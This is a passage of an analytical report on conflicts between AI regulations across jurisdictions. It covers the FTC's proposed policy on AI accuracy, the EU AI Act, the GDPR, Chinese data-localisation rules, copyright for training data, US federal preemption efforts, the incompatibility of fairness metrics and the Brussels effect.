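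A draft policy statement issued in July 2026 by the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), would reach much further. Under the draft, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output towards undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC cites Colorado's AI law as an example of a state law that pushes companies to do this. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency is concerned about liability, because a developer that may have to pay when its customers use a model in a discriminatory way has a reason to change the output.

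When a state or the EU requires a company to reduce discrimination, complying often makes the company's model more accurate. If a bank's training data wrongly recorded women's repaid loans as unpaid, correcting the records would help women and improve the predictions. The alleged conflict arises if changing the model makes its output less accurate and the FTC treats the change as deception.

Some changes do trade accuracy for equality. Even then, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deception under the FTC's proposal by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect. A disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The bank could therefore reduce discriminatory output, disclose that it had done so, and satisfy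 both authorities.

This weakens the FTC's claim that federal law displaces such state laws wherever they conflict. If disclosure makes it possible to obey both, the agency can't argue that obeying both is impossible. It would have to make the looser argument that state laws obstruct a federal purpose. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replies that the FTC has no power to displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that a government agency would violate the First Amendment by judging the accuracy of AI output. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* leaves the scope of displacement and the effect of disclosure as open questions for the courts.

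As currently written, the rules differ but do not conflict. They would conflict if one authority demanded a change that another forbade even with full disclosure. US lending law forbids separate cut-off scores for men and women, so a rule requiring them elsewhere might create such a conflict, but neither Colorado nor the EU has one.

### Data for bias tests and records of decisions

A bank usually needs to know its customers' ethnicity to test whether its model treats ethnic groups equally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This ban does not cover data on sex or age, so the bank can test for bias on those grounds more easily.

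The AI Act provides an exception for bias testing. The original version covered providers of high-risk systems, who had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they had corrected the bias, and show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the Council of the EU. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to limit it to what was strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The July amendment put the new exception in Article 4a.

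New York's hiring law, which requires an independent auditor to calculate results by race, doesn't conflict with the European duty because the two concern different people. An employer can give the auditor data on New York applicants and keep its European applicants' data in Europe.

Record-keeping rules raise a similar problem. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while the GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR resolves this conflict by making an exception to the right to erasure when EU or member-state law requires a company to keep the data, but the exception does not cover duties under foreign law. Korea requires providers of high-impact AI to keep documents on their safety measures for five years. A bank that put European customers' names in those documents could not cite Korean law to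 refuse erasure. It can avoid the problem by leaving the names out, because Korea requires only proof of the safety measures.

A conflict between a court order and a foreign privacy law can be harder to work around. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. The order ended that September. The GDPR has an exception for legal claims, but lawyers can disagree about whether it covers millions of conversations with people who have nothing to do with the case. If it doesn't, keeping a European's log breaks EU law and deleting it breaks the order, so no software setting can comply with both.

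Rules on where data must stay can produce an even clearer conflict. Chinese law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle large amounts of personal data, to store that data in China. It also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and this ban probably also covers market regulators. Article 74 of the AI Act entitles European authorities to full access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system. A company might train a medical system on patient records held in Shanghai and sell it in Germany after the rules for AI in products take effect in August 2028. If the German authority asks for the records and the Chinese government refuses permission, the company must break one of the two laws.

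Separate storage would solve this for logs, because German logs never need to enter China. But the company used the same training data for every market, so separating storage would not be enough there, and the company would have to train the European version on other records.

### Copyright in training data

Countries disagree about whether developers may copy books, articles and pictures to train a model. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits copying for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the work, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Singapore permits copying for computational data analysis if the developer has lawful access to the work, and a contract cannot take this right away. EU law permits commercial text and data mining, but owners can opt out, and for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable.

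The drafters of the AI Act tried to stop developers from training models in Tokyo on works whose owners had opted out in Europe and then selling the finished models in Paris. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs. According to Recital 106, this applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the training took place.

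It is debatable whether this duty covers copies made outside the EU. Infringement normally depends on where someone makes the copy, so a copy made lawfully in Tokyo doesn't infringe French copyright. A developer could argue that a policy to comply with EU copyright law therefore need not cover such a copy. The recital supports the opposite reading, but it isn't binding.

Even on the strictest reading, the rules don't conflict, because Japan and Singapore permit developers to use these works but don't require it, just as British law permitted the reinsurers' conduct. A developer that leaves out every work with a valid opt-out can sell the same model in all three places.

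The difference between European and Japanese rules on training material may be one of the most expensive for a developer. A developer can quickly change a label for each country, but it may have to retrain a finished model to remove a million articles. A developer that considers Europe only after training has already chosen which material to use. Japanese practice may be closer to Europe's than the text of Article 30-4 suggests. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs indicated that the exception might not apply if a developer bypassed technical blocks to copy material that the owner planned to sell as a database for analysis.

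### Washington against the states

As of 29 November 2026, the US federal government had spent a year trying to displace state AI laws but had not done so by statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement.

The order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so the order did not repeal or suspend any state law.

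The courts have decided little so far, as a lawsuit over Colorado's original AI Act shows. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the Act. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the only state AI law that the order had named. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI while the court considered whether to block it. In May, before any ruling, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices. This gave the federal government much of what it wanted, but did not establish that it had the power to demand it.

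In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to a picture of a person. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported the company. A federal court refused to suspend the law in September, and xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the ruling is little indication of whether xAI's free-speech claim will succeed. Since 2 December the EU has also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. No federal law requires a company to offer nudification, so xAI can comply with both bans by switching the feature off.

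Congress could limit states' power to regulate AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early draft of the FRONTIER Act in June, and its sponsors introduced the bill in July. It would prevent states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

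Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let states keep rules stricter than the federal law, but not weaker ones. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the revision's chances there.

A floor is easy to apply when one rule is clearly stricter. If federal law allowed 15 days for an incident report and California allowed 10, California's rule would stand. But suppose California allowed 10 days and covered only the largest developers, while federal law allowed 15 and covered all developers. Each would be stricter in one respect. Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and who would make the comparison.

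No federal statute has displaced the state laws, so for now there is no conflict to resolve. Companies have to follow the state laws unless a court blocks them.

### Recording a conflict in a shared control set

If countries' rules differ but don't conflict, a shared control set can hold one control with a parameter, such as a deadline or a retention period, set for each country. If the rules conflict but the company can separate its markets, the set needs separate versions of the control. If neither approach works, the entry should stop the automatic process and send the question to a lawyer.

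| Subject | Verdict | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and deadlines | Differ | A number for each country, with its trigger |
| Role names | Differ | The company's role in each country |
| Labels | Differ | One combined label, or a setting for each country |
| Political content | Conflict for very large services in the EU | A separate version for China |
| Neutral output and discrimination | Differ, given clear disclosure | A disclosure for each market, and a lawyer's review of FTC policy |
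| Sensitive data for bias tests | Differ | Permitted data for each group of customers |
| Logs | Differ, but a court order can create a conflict | A retention period for each country, and a lawyer for court orders |
| Training data held in China | Conflict if Beijing refuses access | A lawyer's decision before training, and possibly a separate model |
| Copyright | Differ | One rule on opt-outs, applied before training |
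| US federal and state law | No conflict yet | State controls stay on, with a date for review |

An entry for a true conflict should name both provisions and the facts that make them apply, explain why no design satisfies both, and record the decision, who made it, and when. Without the facts, an engineer could treat a conflict over hospital data in Shanghai as a ban on all Chinese data.

Policy engines need particular care because they can apply one country's law over another's without anyone making that decision. In the engine built by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, a prohibition overrides any number of permissions. This is usually sensible, because obeying a prohibition rarely breaks a permission. But suppose an American court order forbids the bank to delete a log that the GDPR requires it to delete. If someone had coded the GDPR's duty as a permission to delete, the engine would keep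 the log and report no problem.

### What SCITUS proposes for Canada

SCITUS, the framework that attaches Canadian rules to the NIST functions, sorts requirements by how they relate. Etemad finds 23 that overlap, such as telling people that an organisation is using AI, and these can share a control. Others are complementary, such as the federal impact assessment and Quebec's privacy assessment, and an organisation has to do both. Etemad finds only two potential conflicts:

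- Federal rules call for outside peer review of high-impact systems, while Ontario emphasises internal governance. Etemad's answer is to do both.
- Quebec's rules cover all automated decisions that use personal information, including those that federal rules treat as low-impact. Etemad's answer is to apply the strictest requirement.

Neither is a conflict by the test used here, because Etemad gives a single design that satisfies both sides in each case. Canada is therefore a rather easy trial for the method. The rule "apply the strictest requirement" can't be used when one law requires what another forbids, because neither law is stricter.

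SCITUS handles documents more convincingly. An organisation keeps one full record and generates a separate view for each jurisdiction, with the sections and format that the authority expects. A single notice can serve Canada's federal government, Ontario, Quebec and Alberta if it includes the elements each requires. This would also work across national borders if the full record can lawfully be kept in one place.

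Etemad also describes four trade-offs that adopting the strictest rule cannot settle: openness against security, bias testing against privacy, one definition of fairness against another, and accuracy against fairness. A governance committee weighs each one and documents its reasons. To test for bias, it can combine voluntary answers from applicants with synthetic data and outside audits. In Etemad's hypothetical visa case, 23% of applicants disclose their demographic details. A real department would have to check whether the other 77% differed from them, since people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

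Conflicting definitions of fairness could lead to conflicts between countries' rules. Suppose a model flags borrowers it predicts will default. In each group, it flags 75% of the borrowers who would default, and 60% of those it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 200 |
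| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 200 of 600 (33.3%) |

A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but good borrowers in group B are almost three times as likely to get one by mistake. This is not a fault in the model. If p is the share of a group that would default, t the share of defaulters the model catches, and v the share of flags that are correct, then the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged is

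p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Suppose default rates differ between groups, but a model catches the same share of defaulters in each group and its flags are equally reliable for each. The share of good borrowers it wrongly flags must then differ between groups, unless the model makes no mistakes or catches nobody. If one country required flags to be equally reliable for every group, and another required equal error rates across groups for both good and bad borrowers, no useful model could then satisfy both rules unless it predicted perfectly.

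No rulebook discussed here requires either. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but doesn't specify a metric, and New York requires employers to publish a ratio but not to reach a particular one. This vague wording makes the laws hard to code, but also makes them easier to obey together. If regulators replace it with numbers, as supporters of automated checks want, they could create new conflicts. Standards bodies in different countries would therefore do well to compare their metrics before they set thresholds.

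A committee can choose between lawful options, such as two fairness metrics that the law allows, but it has no authority to excuse the organisation from a law. If two statutes really conflict, the organisation needs legal advice and probably needs to talk to both regulators.

### Will the EU's rules become the global default?

Conflicts would matter less if everyone ended up following one rulebook. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that this often happens with EU law, and calls it the Brussels effect. The argument runs:

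1. The EU market is too large for most global companies to abandon.
2. The EU writes strict rules and has the capacity to enforce them.
3. Companies often find one worldwide product cheaper than several versions.
4. So they follow the EU's rules everywhere, and may then press their own governments to adopt similar ones.

The AI Act has the legal reach this requires because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers based anywhere in the world if they place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. Most of the leading American developers also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

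Korea's AI law is the best evidence that other governments have copied the approach. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following the example of the EU and Colorado acts. Like the EU act, it lists sensitive uses and attaches extra duties to them.

A company that complies with the EU's AI Act will find Korea's law familiar, but the details differ. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, writes that many observers expected Korea's draft decree to echo the EU's approach, and that it did not. Korea's compute threshold is ten times higher, its fines stop at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and most enforcement is on hold for at least a year. In CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the entry on student assessment covers nothing beyond secondary school, while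 the EU's education category also covers universities.

Other governments have moved further away. Japan chose voluntary guidelines, Colorado replaced its law, and the EU postponed its own high-risk rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Financial Times report that the EU has so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global pact. The EU has renewed its efforts since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and is also pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

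Bradford's third step is the weakest for AI, because companies can vary software by country much more easily than a car or a chemical. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere. Labels, refusals and disclosures are mostly settings that a company can change based on the user's location.

The argument is stronger for choices that a company makes once. A developer that excludes opted-out works from its training data has followed the EU's rule for customers in every country. The same is true of safety tests on a general-purpose model, since the developer has little reason to test it less carefully for Brazil. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in 2022 and expected the effect to be particularly likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test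 that prediction properly until the EU's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.
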